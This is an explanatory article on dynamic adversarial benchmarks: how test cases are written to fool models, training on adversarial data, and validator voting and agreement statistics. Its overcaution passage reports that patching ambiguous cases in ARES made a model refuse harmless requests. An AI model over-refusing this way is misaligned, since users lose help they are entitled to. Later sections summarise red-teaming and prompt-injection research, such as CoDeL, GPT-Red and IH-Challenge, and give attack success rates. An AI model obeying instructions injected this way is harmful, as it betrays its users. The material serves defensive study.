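| Questions answered worst, plus a suggested answer | 44.2 seconds | 9.46% | 11 minutes |

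Writers did best with suggested questions that the target model had already answered incorrectly. Bartolo and colleagues expected these questions to be worse on average, since a model can also give a "wrong" answer to a question that makes no sense. Writers then had to turn a faulty question into a fair one, which seems to be easier than inventing an attack. The suggestions helped even writers who had no live model to attack. When the generator was trained only on ordinary SQuAD questions, the model's error rate on these writers' questions was 4.02%, more than twice its rate on questions from unaided writers who were trying to beat it.

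The fastest version in the table produced better training data than the version with the most confirmed errors. Bartolo and colleagues trained new models on each collection and tested them on the "Beat the AI" questions written against BERT. Models trained on unaided questions scored an F1 of 34.2, and those trained on questions from the version with the 9.46% error rate scored 36.2. Models trained on questions from the fastest version, which offered the most probable questions and a suggested answer, scored 40.3.

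The experiment was about training data. In a test set, suggestions would carry an extra risk, because patterns in the generator's output could become artifacts, just as a crowdworker's habits can.

### Letting programs write the attacks

Programs can also alter text without a human writer, but much of what they produce is useless. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (Cao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) cites AdvGLUE, an adversarial version of GLUE. About 90% of the examples generated automatically for it either changed the meaning of the original or caused annotators to disagree.

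An automatic attack keeps the original sentence's label, so the label is wrong if the edit changes the answer. This is less of a problem in DynaSent, where writers could turn praise into a complaint because validators labeled the new sentence.

To build a test for Tibetan, Cao and colleagues used programs to swap syllables in news headlines and opinionated sentences. They discarded any version whose edit distance from the original was more than a tenth of the text's length. Three annotators then rated how closely each remaining text matched the original in look and meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. A text entered the benchmark only if all three gave it a 4 or a 5.

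In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026), people and language models rewrote statements to mislead a classifier that distinguishes truthful statements from deceptive ones. Then 349 raters judged whether the best attempts still followed from a summary of the original statement.

Language models can write whole test items, but these need checking too. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), human annotators found that about 10% of the items in LatestEval, a machine-generated benchmark, were unfaithful to their source or unanswerable.

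Valid questions can still make a poor test. *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025) compares human-written and model-written versions of two reading comprehension benchmarks, CondaQA, which focuses on negation, and DROP, which requires steps such as counting and arithmetic. The researchers had people answer the generated questions and used only those on which at least two-thirds of the answers agreed. With one exception, models scored higher on the generated versions. The generated version of CondaQA also ranked the models differently. The change in ranking is the more serious fault, because an easy test can still be useful if it ranks the better model first.

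### How practitioners write adversarial tests now

Many people who write difficult test cases today do so to develop an application, not to publish a benchmark. For *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, Lee and Kahng (2026) interviewed five practitioners who build products on large language models. Their test sets were often informal, such as a list of examples in a shared document. On one team, three developers would try about 100 queries over an hour or two and settle on the model's current instructions if the results looked good. Another practitioner said formal human review was feasible only about once a month.

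Lee and Kahng built a tool that organizes this tinkering into something like rounds. A language model proposes inputs that the current instructions may handle badly. When the user marks a response as wrong and explains why, the tool generates three similar inputs, suggests a change to the instructions and reruns all the saved cases. Sixteen participants, recruited through university mailing lists, used it to write rules for moderating online comments. They also did the task without the tool's suggestions, coming up with all the test comments themselves.

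With the tool, 51.9% of the test comments exposed a failure, compared with 26.7% of those participants wrote unaided. Some of this difference may come from the similar inputs, since a comment that closely resembles a known failure is likely to fail too. Participants also decided what counted as a failure, and no validators checked their judgments. Still, the assisted tests covered 58% of the 24 categories that Lee and Kahng had defined, such as sarcasm or criticism of staff, compared with 49% for the unaided tests.

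The share of model-generated test cases that expose a failure depends heavily on how the language model is prompted. In a simulation with fixed moderation rules, Lee and Kahng found that 3.1% of the inputs exposed a failure when they asked for typical comments, and 49.7% did when they asked for comments that would make the moderator fail.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who work on datasets for red teaming, the practice of attacking a model to draw out harmful responses. The interviewees' sources resemble DynaSent's. Some collected existing attacks, including one team that gathered forum posts in which users discussed how to "tame" a chatbot. Others wrote prompts from scratch, and ten of the 22 reused existing datasets.

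Reusing an existing dataset saves effort and makes results comparable with earlier work, but its gaps carry over to the new one. One interviewee complained that many entries in BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions, were rewordings of the same harmful action. Another relied on language models for a broad range of topics and on people for subtler attacks.

Live attacks also continue, but they produce too many examples to assign five validators to each, as DynaSent did. One interviewee had helped run a competition that produced more than 2 million interactions, too many for people to read. Practitioners with large datasets often use classifiers or other language models to judge the examples.

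These interviews reflect academic practice better than work inside AI companies, since 15 of the 22 interviewees were PhD students and only three came from industry. All had a background in computer science, and none reported working with experts from other fields on red teaming. Kiela and colleagues had predicted in 2021 that linguists would become essential to this work as models got harder to fool.

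## Whether training on more rounds produces better models

Each round of a dynamic benchmark produces training data as well as a test, and part of the case for the method is that training on this data will improve the next model. The evidence from DynaSent is mixed. Its second model did much better on the first round's test set but worse on Yelp and Amazon reviews. Two controlled experiments from 2021 compared adversarial with ordinary writing, and their results at first seem to contradict each other. Both used models of the BERT and RoBERTa generation, so the scores themselves are out of date.

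### One round, with writers assigned at random

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned crowdworkers to three groups in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool a model built on ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model to fool. All three groups saw the same passages, the first 100 words of Wikipedia articles, and wrote five questions about each. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage, and workers trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong, so they could double their pay. The project took seven months and cost about $50,000.

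The researchers then used the attack on BERT to build three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. If two of an attacker's five questions about a passage had fooled BERT, those two went into the first set. The second set received two of the five chosen at random, whether or not they had fooled BERT, and the third received two ordinary questions about the same passage. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA ten times on each set and tested them on the three "Beat the AI" datasets and on 12 others, with material that includes news, trivia, textbooks and biomedical articles.

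The table gives plain averages of the published exact-match scores, meaning the percentage of answers that match the reference answer exactly:

| Model | Training questions | "Beat the AI" (3 datasets) | Other datasets (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Successful attacks | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| BERT | Random sample of attacks | 19.5 | 30.2 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 17.7 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Successful attacks | 32.8 | 38.0 |
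| RoBERTa | Random sample of attacks | 33.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa | Ordinary | 24.3 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Successful attacks | 20.6 | 29.5 |
| ELECTRA | Random sample of attacks | 24.0 | 34.5 |
| ELECTRA | Ordinary | 20.6 | 35.9 |

When trained on successful attacks, RoBERTa gained 8.5 points on the adversarial tests and lost 5.9 on the other datasets. BERT gained nothing on the adversarial tests and lost almost ten points on the other datasets. On nine of the 12 datasets, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions. On BioASQ, the biomedical set, it scored 35.1 with ordinary questions and 23.5 with successful attacks. The main exception was DROP, on which RoBERTa scored 34.1 with successful attacks and 24.4 with ordinary questions. DROP's question writers had also worked against a model, and the attackers in this study favored numerical questions like those in DROP.

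Training on random samples of attacks did much less harm. For RoBERTa, it produced the whole gain on the adversarial tests and lowered scores on other tests by only 1.3 points. Most of the damage therefore came from discarding failed attacks. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model may matter more than succeeding.

One likely reason is that training only on successful attacks gives a model few of the plain questions that fill other datasets. BERT seems to have been good at questions about dates, and the writers noticed. Of 1,130 development questions of each kind, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 103 randomly sampled attacks and 50 successful attacks. Wrong answers in the data could be another reason. Validators checked only about a fifth of the questions, so writers' mistakes could accumulate among the "successful" attacks. The study's design cannot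 separate these two explanations.

Adding the attacks to existing data did not remove the problem. RoBERTa trained on 23,100 existing questions averaged 46.6 on the 12 datasets. Adding the ordinary questions raised this average to 47.7, and adding the random sample of attacks raised it to 47.0. Adding the successful attacks lowered it to 42.2, even though they increased the training data by half.

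### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that Kaushik's single round was too short a trial. Years of data collection would be too expensive, so they tested this on a smaller task. They took ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and the childhood of the physicist Michael Faraday, and asked crowdworkers to write hypotheses that either followed from a paragraph or did not. With so little material to learn, a model could improve noticeably from one day to the next.

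The researchers ran three versions side by side for 20 rounds, with different workers in each. In the first, the writers had no model to fool. In the second, they tried to fool a RoBERTa model that never changed. In the third, the researchers retrained the RoBERTa model after every round on everything written so far in that version. Each version collected 550 hypotheses per round. Validators labeled every hypothesis without seeing the writer's label, and the researchers kept a hypothesis only if three out of three or four out of five validators agreed.

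The attacks became more elaborate. In round 20, a writer working without a model wrote "michael faraday's mother was named margaret", while one who faced the updated model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which a reader has to check by counting relatives.

The test had about 1,000 hypotheses on the same ten paragraphs. Three of the paper's authors and five other researchers wrote the hypotheses to be difficult, but had no model to try to fool. People got 93.2% of them right.

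For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the best model. Its accuracy then leveled off, while the models trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated target reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. The model trained on attacks against the fixed target scored between the two. All the differences were statistically significant.

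| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses kept after checking | 7,684 | 7,102 | 6,911 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Distinct word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Accuracy of a model that reads only the hypothesis | 75.4% | 69.3% | 69.7% |
| Test accuracy of ALBERT after training | 83.1% | 84.6% | 85.8% |

Wallace and colleagues think the adversarial data has an advantage because it is more varied. Writers who tried to fool a model used a wider range of word pairs, and their hypotheses contained fewer clues to the label. Some annotation artifacts remained. A model given the hypothesis without the paragraph still predicted nearly 70% of the labels correctly, compared with about 55% for always choosing the more common label.

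The last row of the table shows the results of a test of whether the data had become too closely fitted to RoBERTa. ALBERT, another relative of BERT, also did best when trained on the attacks on the updated model, but it made only 16% fewer errors than when trained on ordinary data. Some of the 26% reduction in errors was therefore probably specific to the kind of model that the writers had attacked.

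Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider adversarial examples better value over a long project, because more ordinary data had stopped improving the models. But their results favor ordinary examples for projects of four rounds or fewer.

### Why the two experiments disagree

Kaushik and colleagues tested their models mainly on other people's datasets, whereas Wallace and colleagues tested theirs mainly on the same paragraphs the models had trained on. Wallace and colleagues also tested their final models on two outside inference datasets, HANS and part of MultiNLI, where models trained on each of the three kinds of data were about as accurate as the model they had started from. Neither experiment found a clear benefit from adversarial training data on unfamiliar material.

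Familiar passages do not fully explain the result. Kaushik and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on held-out ordinary questions about the same kind of Wikipedia passage. It answered 74.4% correctly after training on ordinary questions and 67.9% after training on successful attacks. The experts in the other study set out to write challenging hypotheses, which may have favored a model trained on difficult examples.

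The studies also differed greatly in the amount of data per passage. Kaushik's 11,300 training questions come to about three per passage, while the 6,911 hypotheses from Wallace's updated-model version come to nearly 700. Three difficult questions leave most of a passage unexplored. Hundreds cover more of it, especially when writers invent many of them because their old tricks have stopped working. Matching that density on Kaushik's 3,412 training passages would take about 2.4 million examples. Wallace and colleagues hope that their small experiment predicts what would happen at such a scale, but they have not shown that it does.

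Their training data also included the failed attacks, and validators had checked every example. In both respects it was closer to Kaushik's random sample of attacks, which did little harm, than to the successful ones. Anyone who trains on adversarial data would do well to copy this, since keeping the failed attacks takes no extra work.

### What three rounds can guarantee

In *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) studied the question mathematically. They start with a target distribution, which contains every example that matters, weighted by how much it should count. They assume that model builders can always find a model with an error rate of at most *e* on the current training data, and that annotators then find every target example the model gets wrong. The next round's training data consists of equal parts of the original distribution and the errors of each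 earlier model. After the last round, a vote among all the models determines the label for each example.

These assumptions are generous, since real writers find only some of a model's errors. The main results also assume that every label is correct. If some labels are random, the rounds increasingly concentrate on the examples with those labels.

Suppose the original distribution is the same as the target, and write E₁, E₂ and E₃ for the sets of examples that the first three models get wrong. The first model trains on the original distribution alone, so

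P(E₁) ≤ *e*

The second trains on a mixture, half original data and half errors of the first model. Its error rate on the mixture is the average of its error rates on the two halves:

½ P(E₂) + ½ P(E₂ | E₁) ≤ *e*

Neither term can be negative, so neither P(E₂) nor P(E₂ | E₁) can exceed 2*e*. P(E₂ | E₁) is the share of the first model's errors that the second model repeats. For the third model, the mixture has three equal parts, so by the same reasoning the model's error rate on each part cannot exceed 3*e*.

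A majority vote of three goes wrong only where at least two models are wrong. The overlaps are therefore all that matters:

- P(E₁ and E₂) ≤ *e* × 2*e* = 2*e*²
- P(E₁ and E₃) ≤ *e* × 3*e* = 3*e*²
- P(E₂ and E₃) ≤ 2*e* × 3*e* = 6*e*²

The vote's error rate is at most the sum, 11*e*². If each round's model has an error rate *e* of 5% on its training data, the vote errs on at most 2.75% of the target. At 1%, the limit is 0.11%. With a static benchmark the limit is *e*, so three rounds lower the limit a great deal when models are already good, but don't lower it at all when *e* is above about 9%, because 11*e*² is then larger than *e*.

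The guarantee applies to the models' combined vote. For the third model alone, the proof allows an error rate of up to 3*e* on the target, which is higher than the first model's limit. Dynamic benchmarks usually put forward the newest model, so the guarantee doesn't directly apply to them.

### Why further rounds may not help

Shirali and colleagues also prove that no number of further rounds can guarantee an error rate below *e*²/8, no matter how the organizers weight the mixture or the votes. They prove this by constructing a case in which all the models share a small blind spot.

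Suppose that *e* is 5%, and that every model is wrong about the same 0.05% of the target, plus another 1.95% that is different each time. Each model then has an error rate of 2% on the original data. The shared blind spot makes up a fortieth of each model's errors, so a later model that gets it wrong again has an error rate of only 2.5% on the part of the mixture made up of an earlier model's errors. Both rates are within the limit. Annotators report the blind spot in every round, but it is a small part of what they report, and the model builders can stay within the limit without fixing it. The vote is also wrong on the blind spot every time, because all the models make the same mistake.

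This is a worst case. The theorem shows that such a sequence of models can exist, but not how often one would arise. The two limits are also far apart. At an error rate of 5%, three rounds guarantee an error rate of at most 2.75%, while the floor is about 0.03%, nearly 90 times lower. Further rounds could bring large improvements within that gap without contradicting the proof. In a later summary, *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems writes that progress "can stall after a few iterations".

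Shirali and colleagues simulated the process on CIFAR-10, a collection of small color images in ten classes, and on 50,000 sentence pairs from SNLI to see whether stalling happens outside a constructed example. They trained a small model and kept only the examples it got right, so that a perfect score was possible for a model of that size. Then they trained new models in sequence, giving more weight to earlier models' mistakes. They repeated the sequence 100 times on CIFAR-10 and 50 times on SNLI. On both datasets, the average error rate of the models' vote stayed above zero, even after many rounds.

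The sequences that ended badly also tended to resemble the constructed case. Shirali and colleagues measured how much the early models' shared errors overlapped with the errors of the vote. This measure, taken at round 4 in one simulation and round 6 in the other, correlated with the final error rate at 0.46 and 0.68. The vote's error rate at those points barely predicted the final error rate. Shared errors therefore seem to be a real cause of stalling. But the simulations used very small models and only reweighted a fixed set of examples, with no person to think of new kinds of attack.

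None of this conflicts with the 20-round experiment. Wallace and colleagues' final model still got 15.6% of the test wrong. If *e* were that high, the floor would be 0.3%, so the model had plenty of room to improve before reaching any limit in the theory. The theory also assumes unlimited data and a fixed *e*, whereas each real round added several hundred examples, which can lower *e* itself. Wallace and colleagues also tested whether adversarial data worked better than ordinary data, not whether it could eliminate errors. They stopped at 20 rounds because their models' scores on held-out data were leveling off, which is consistent with returns that eventually diminish.

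Shirali and colleagues find a design with a better guarantee. The organizers run three rounds, combine the three models into one by majority vote, and ask annotators to attack the combined model. They add its errors to the original data, run another three rounds, and then do all this once more. The final vote among the three combined models has an error rate on the order of *e*³ instead of *e*². Shirali and colleagues had hoped for *e*⁴ but proved that the design cannot guarantee it. The design takes nine rounds of model building, which must run in sequence because separate teams might find the same weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues ran more than nine rounds, but those rounds took a day each and covered ten paragraphs.

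### Language models retrained on attacks

Companies now routinely retrain language models on attacks, mostly for safety. Microsoft's Phi-3 models are an early example. In *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024) describe a "break-fix" cycle in which a team attacked the model, the developers added training data for the weaknesses the team had found, and the team attacked again. They report that the repeated rounds significantly reduced harmful output. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024) applied four rounds of the older method to German hate speech, collecting 10,996 examples and retraining the classifier on all the data after each round.

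Studies from 2025 and 2026 that retrain a language model over several rounds of human attack, with ordinary data for comparison, are hard to find. The closest may be *IH-Challenge* (2026), which retrains a model once on rules for which instructions to follow when they conflict. The study's 127 paid attackers could refine their attempts to make models break these rules. They succeeded in 36.2% of cases against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against a version retrained on the *IH-Challenge* tasks, although they made more attempts per task against the retrained version. The attackers worked on the same types of task that the training data covered, so the result, like that of Wallace and colleagues, applies to conditions similar to those in training.

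Programs now do much of the attacking, because human attacks are slow and expensive to collect. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a program could make one round of human attacks more useful by generating others like them. The researchers trained a text generator on the attacks from ANLI's first round and had it produce more in the same style. For example, it combined a statement about population growth in Nassau County with a passage about a ski resort to get "Crystal Mountain population increased from 2010 to 2016." A BERT model trained on the real first-round attacks scored 32.5% on round 2 and 29.4% on round 3, no better than guessing. Adding the generated attacks to the training data raised those scores to 43.4% and 40.2%. However, ANLI's later rounds were already fixed, so no one wrote new attacks against the improved model.

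More recent systems let the attacking program learn too. *DARWIN* (2026) nearly repeats the design of Wallace and colleagues, with a program in place of the writers. It compares several ways of training a guard, a model that detects unsafe content, with the same budget and number of samples. A guard trained on a fixed set of attacks detected 89.6% of unsafe content across nine benchmarks. Guards that faced a live attacker with a fixed repertoire detected 90.3% or 92.5%, depending on the size of the repertoire, and one whose attacker kept evolving detected 95.0%. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) likewise found that models became safer when trained against an adaptive attacker than against a static one. Updating the opponent thus seems to help modern language models too, at least in safety training.

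*CoDeL* (2026) suggests why. It studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Training against a fixed set of attacks cut their success rate from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds, and eventually to zero, which left the defender almost nothing more to learn from them. Against an evolving attacker, the success rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds, but the defender still had new attacks to learn from. When the researchers stopped updating the defender and let only the attacker learn, the attacker's success rate climbed from 27.3% to 66.2%.

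Progress can still level off early. In *FORK* (2026), the average success rate of a series of attackers fell from 51.0% to 36.5% after the first update to a guardrail and to 32.7% after the second. Two more updates brought no improvement. These figures come from the cases used in training, so they describe the course of training better than they predict performance on new attacks. The pattern resembles the stall in Shirali and colleagues' theory, but the cause may be different.

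Outside safety, *Exploring Weaknesses in Function Call Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested adversarial training on a small model that turns requests into calls to software tools. Requests written to expose the model's weaknesses were better training data than requests a language model simply generated. A second round clearly improved the model further with two of the three training methods.

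Whether programs can match the variety of human attacks is less certain. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an attacking model that, on average, beat human attackers in a set of prompt injection scenarios, but cautions that this does not make the model better in general. Attacking programs may also start to repeat themselves. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) compared each new attack with the most similar one from the previous iteration. In the early iterations, 13.4% of new attacks most resembled a past success, compared with 9.3% expected by chance. Such attacks were about 13 percentage points more likely to work, so the repetition makes sense for an attacker, but Wallace and colleagues wanted the opposite from their writers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) concludes from its developers' experience that regular attacks by people remain essential, because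 a system tuned only on synthetic tests can overfit to those tests.

Sometimes the attackers run out of clear failures. *ARES* (2026) used an automated attacker to find weaknesses in a language model, repaired them and attacked again. The rate at which it found weaknesses fell from 63.5% to 4.3%. Many of the remaining cases were ambiguous requests where people could reasonably disagree about when help becomes harmful, and trying to eliminate them tended to make the model refuse harmless requests. Someone has to decide the right response to such a request before another round of training can repair the model's behavior on it.

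## How labels are checked and reduced to one answer

Dynamic benchmarks usually get their gold labels from a vote among validators. The rule for counting votes determines which examples reach the test set and how much disagreement remains visible.

### Three ways to count votes

In ANLI, two validators checked only the examples that appeared to have fooled the model, and a tie-breaker settled disagreements. Potts and colleagues collected five votes on every DynaSent sentence, whether or not it had fooled the model. A sentence needed three matching votes to get a gold label, or four if it was in the development or test set. Wallace and colleagues accepted a unanimous vote of three, and asked two more people only when the first three disagreed. They also dropped anything that more than one validator flagged as "bad", such as spam.

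The projects also differ in how they handle examples without an agreed label. About 11% of the training sentences in DynaSent's first round have no majority label, and Potts and colleagues published them with all five votes. Wallace and colleagues discarded between 30% and 37% of their hypotheses, depending on the version of the experiment.

A little probability shows how strict each rule is. Suppose that 70% of all possible validators would call a sentence negative, and that five of them vote independently. The chance that exactly *k* of the five choose "negative" is

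C(5, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(5 − *k*)

where C(5, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of five. This gives 31% for three votes, 36% for four and 17% for five. "Negative" therefore gets at least three votes 84% of the time, but at least four only 53% of the time. The same arithmetic works for the other rules:

| Share of people who would choose the label | ANLI: two of up to three validators | DynaSent gold label: 3 of 5 | DynaSent test set: 4 of 5 | Wallace: 3 of 3, or 4 of 5 |
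|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 92% | 93% |
| 80% | 90% | 94% | 74% | 76% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 53% | 56% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 34% | 37% |

The 4-of-5 rule rejects about a quarter of the sentences on which 80% of people would agree, and it admits a third of those on which only 60% would. Some contested examples therefore enter the test set because at least four of their five validators happened to agree. The rule that Wallace and colleagues used is almost as strict but needs fewer votes. When 90% of people agree on a question with two possible answers, it needs about 3.5 votes per example instead of five.

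DynaSent paid validators $0.25 to label ten sentences, so five votes on one sentence cost only 12.5 cents. Finding reliable validators was the larger expense.

### Removing validators who disagree

Potts and colleagues uploaded the first round's sentences in batches of 3,000 to 5,000. After each batch, they calculated how often each validator agreed with the majority. They removed anyone who disagreed more than 80% of the time and got new votes on the sentences that person labeled. These validators still received their pay, and their removal did not harm their standing on Mechanical Turk.

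An 80% limit is very lenient. A person who picked one of the four options at random would disagree with the majority about 75% of the time, and would often stay in the pool. A person who always clicked "no sentiment" would have matched more than half of the majority labels in the training set, because neutral sentences are common there. The limit mostly catches people who do worse than chance, perhaps because they misunderstood the labels or kept choosing a rare one. Someone who took the task seriously but heard sarcasm where others didn't would be unlikely to reach the limit, since most review sentences are not that hard to read.

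The next step is more likely to remove sincere minority judgments. Relabeling had left many sentences with more than five votes, and for these Potts and colleagues kept only the votes of the validators who agreed with the majority most often. A careful reader with unusual judgment was therefore less likely to have their vote kept than a more conventional reader who labeled the same sentence. The published votes probably understate the disagreement in the original votes.

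Potts and colleagues report that, by their own intuitions, the process substantially improved the labels, but they acknowledge that they don't know why particular validators disagreed. The reason could be inattention, poor reading comprehension, or "a genuinely different perspective on what examples convey". The screening was probably worthwhile for a test set of clear cases, but it is harder to defend if the five votes are meant to represent public opinion. A common alternative is to mix in questions with known answers and remove people who get those wrong. If the questions are easy enough, this tests attention without penalizing an unusual view of a hard sentence.

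Annotators also disagree with themselves. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four language tasks. A single vote against the majority is therefore weak evidence that the annotator was careless or firmly holds a different view.

Discarding a lot of bad work is expensive. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) compares people and language models at deciding whether "they" is singular or plural. The researchers had to disregard 23 of their 41 crowdworkers but still paid them, which raised the cost of 100 usable examples from $40.98 to $93.33. Local students cost less by that measure, at $68.75 per 100 examples.

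### Fleiss' kappa

Researchers usually report agreement among validators as Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance. The calculation starts with one example. If *n* people vote and *n*ⱼ of them choose label *j*, the example's agreement is the share of all pairs of voters who chose the same label:

P = Σ *n*ⱼ(*n*ⱼ − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1)

With five votes, the denominator is 5 × 4 = 20. A 5–0 vote gives 20/20, or 1. A 4–1 vote gives (4 × 3 + 1 × 0)/20, or 0.6, and a 3–2 vote gives (3 × 2 + 2 × 1)/20, or 0.4. One dissenter lowers the score from 1 to 0.6 because that person disagrees with four others.

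Kappa then compares the average of these scores, P̄, with the agreement expected if people voted at random while using each label as often as they actually did. That expected agreement, Pₑ, is the sum of the squared shares of the labels:

κ = (P̄ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

In an example with three sentences, the first gets five positive votes, the second gets four negative and one neutral, and the third gets three neutral and two positive. Average agreement is (1 + 0.6 + 0.4)/3, or 0.67. Of the 15 votes, seven are positive, four negative and four neutral, so expected agreement is (7/15)² + (4/15)² + (4/15)², or 0.36. Kappa is (0.67 − 0.36)/(1 − 0.36), about 0.48, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

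For DynaSent, kappa is about 0.62 on the first round's development and test sets, and 0.68 and 0.67 on the second round's. These values cover only sentences that passed the 4-of-5 rule, so for each sentence either all pairs of annotators agree or 60% of them do. The three gold labels are equally common, which puts expected agreement close to one third, and kappa would therefore be about 0.4 even if every sentence had a dissenter. For kappa to reach the reported values, a little over a third of the first round's test sentences must have been unanimous, and somewhat more than two-fifths of the second round's. Kappa would almost certainly be lower for the training data, which include the sentences without a majority.

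Nie and colleagues report kappas of 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 for ANLI's three rounds, counting the labels of the writer and the first two validators as votes. These figures also cover only development and test examples, all of them confirmed errors. With three voters, a 2–1 split has an agreement score of 1/3, the same as chance when three labels are equally common. Kappa then equals the share of examples on which all three people agreed, so they were unanimous on 72% of examples in the first round and 68% in the third.

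Comparing ANLI's values with DynaSent's reveals little, although ANLI's look slightly better. DynaSent's selection rule alone guarantees a kappa of about 0.4, while ANLI's rule guarantees nothing above 0. ANLI's validators also chose among three labels instead of four.

### What a human score of 88 means

Potts and colleagues calculated human F1 scores of 88 for the first round and 90 for the second. They shuffled the five votes on each sentence to create five artificial annotators, scored each one against the gold labels, and averaged the results.

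They call the estimate conservative because it gives full weight to the one person who disagreed in each 4–1 vote. That person may have been tired or clicked the wrong button, and an attentive reader might do better. As further evidence, they cite the 614 of 1,280 validators in the first round, and 116 of 244 in the second, who never disagreed with the gold label.

The perfect records are less impressive given how few sentences they cover. Half of the first round's validators labeled 45 sentences or fewer, and only about 7% of the sentences went into the development and test sets, so a typical validator labeled about three sentences in those sets. A validator who agrees with the gold label 87% of the time has a 66% chance of matching it on all three.

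The way the researchers chose the sentences also inflates the human score. Under the 4-of-5 rule, at least 80% of the votes on every test sentence match the gold label, so the human average cannot fall below 80% however hard the sentences are. The researchers used the same five votes to set the label, decide whether to admit the sentence, and measure human performance.

In the earlier example, 60% of people would call the sentence negative. If it gets into the test set with that label, its five recorded votes match the label about 85% of the time on average, while a sixth person would match it 60% of the time. Only new votes would give a fair estimate of how often people agree with the label. Comparing each recorded vote with the other four wouldn't fix this, because removing one vote from a 4–1 or 5–0 result leaves the same winner.

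Wallace and colleagues did collect new votes for their expert-written test. They first had 15 crowdworkers label each hypothesis and removed the 21 hypotheses on which nine or fewer chose the intended label. They then collected five more labels per hypothesis and used these to calculate human accuracy, which was 93.2%. The votes behind that figure therefore played no part in choosing the examples, though it can't be compared directly with DynaSent's 88 and 90 because their task had only two possible answers.

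Careless mistakes lower DynaSent's human baseline, while leaving out most contested sentences raises it. Potts and colleagues don't say how large either effect is, and their data aren't enough to determine it. A model that scores 88 has matched the average validator's agreement with the group. A model could score well above that, because always predicting the majority's choice would score 100, which almost no individual would do over many sentences.

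### Giving reliable validators more weight

Majority voting gives every annotator the same weight. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing any of the right answers. They were working on patient records, where different observers may record the same fact differently. Their method became a standard way to combine crowdworkers' labels. *Fast Dawid-Skene* (2018) presents a faster variant meant for sentiment votes.

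It can work without an answer key because how often validators agree with one another is evidence of how accurate each one is. Suppose three validators, A, B and C, label 100 sentences as positive or negative. All three agree on 47 sentences. B alone disagrees on 21, C alone on another 21, and A alone on 11. So A agrees with B on 68 sentences and with C on 68, but B and C agree on only 58. The simplest explanation is that A is usually right and that B and C make separate mistakes.

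In a simplified version, where the two labels are equally common and each validator is equally accurate on both, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Start with the majority label for every sentence.
2. Estimate each validator's accuracy from those labels. A matches 89 of 100, and B and C match 79 each.
3. Use the accuracies to recalculate the probability of each label. On the 11 sentences where A stands alone, the case for A's label is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039, and the case for the other label is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. A's label has a probability of 0.039/(0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.
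4. Estimate the accuracies again, now counting in fractions. For each of the 11 sentences, A gets credit for 0.36 of a correct answer and B and C for 0.64 each. A comes out at 88%, and B and C at 75%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

On the second pass, the probability of A's label rises to 46%, and on the third it reaches 50%. Dawid and Skene called the procedure "slow but sure", and the probability takes many more passes to settle at 78%, with A's accuracy at 95% and the others' at 70%. The algorithm now chooses A's label over the majority's on all 11 sentences.

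The full version doesn't assume that a validator is equally good at everything. It estimates a table for each person, called a confusion matrix, with the probability of every answer given every true label. A validator might recognize complaints reliably but often label neutral sentences positive, for instance, and the algorithm would then give that person's "positive" less weight. It also estimates how common each label is. The probability of a true label *y*, given the votes, is proportional to

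P(*y*) × P(vote 1 | *y*) × P(vote 2 | *y*) × …

Potts and colleagues knew about the method but used the plain majority, on the grounds that their screening had already favored the best validators. The method would also have had very little data for many validators. With four options, each validator's confusion matrix has 12 independent numbers to estimate, and half of the validators in the second round labeled 20 sentences or fewer. Variants that share information between validators need less data.

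### One true label

*Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* explains that multiplying the probabilities is valid only if validators' answers are independent once the true label is known. If B and C both miss the same kind of sarcasm, the algorithm counts their shared mistake as two independent pieces of evidence.

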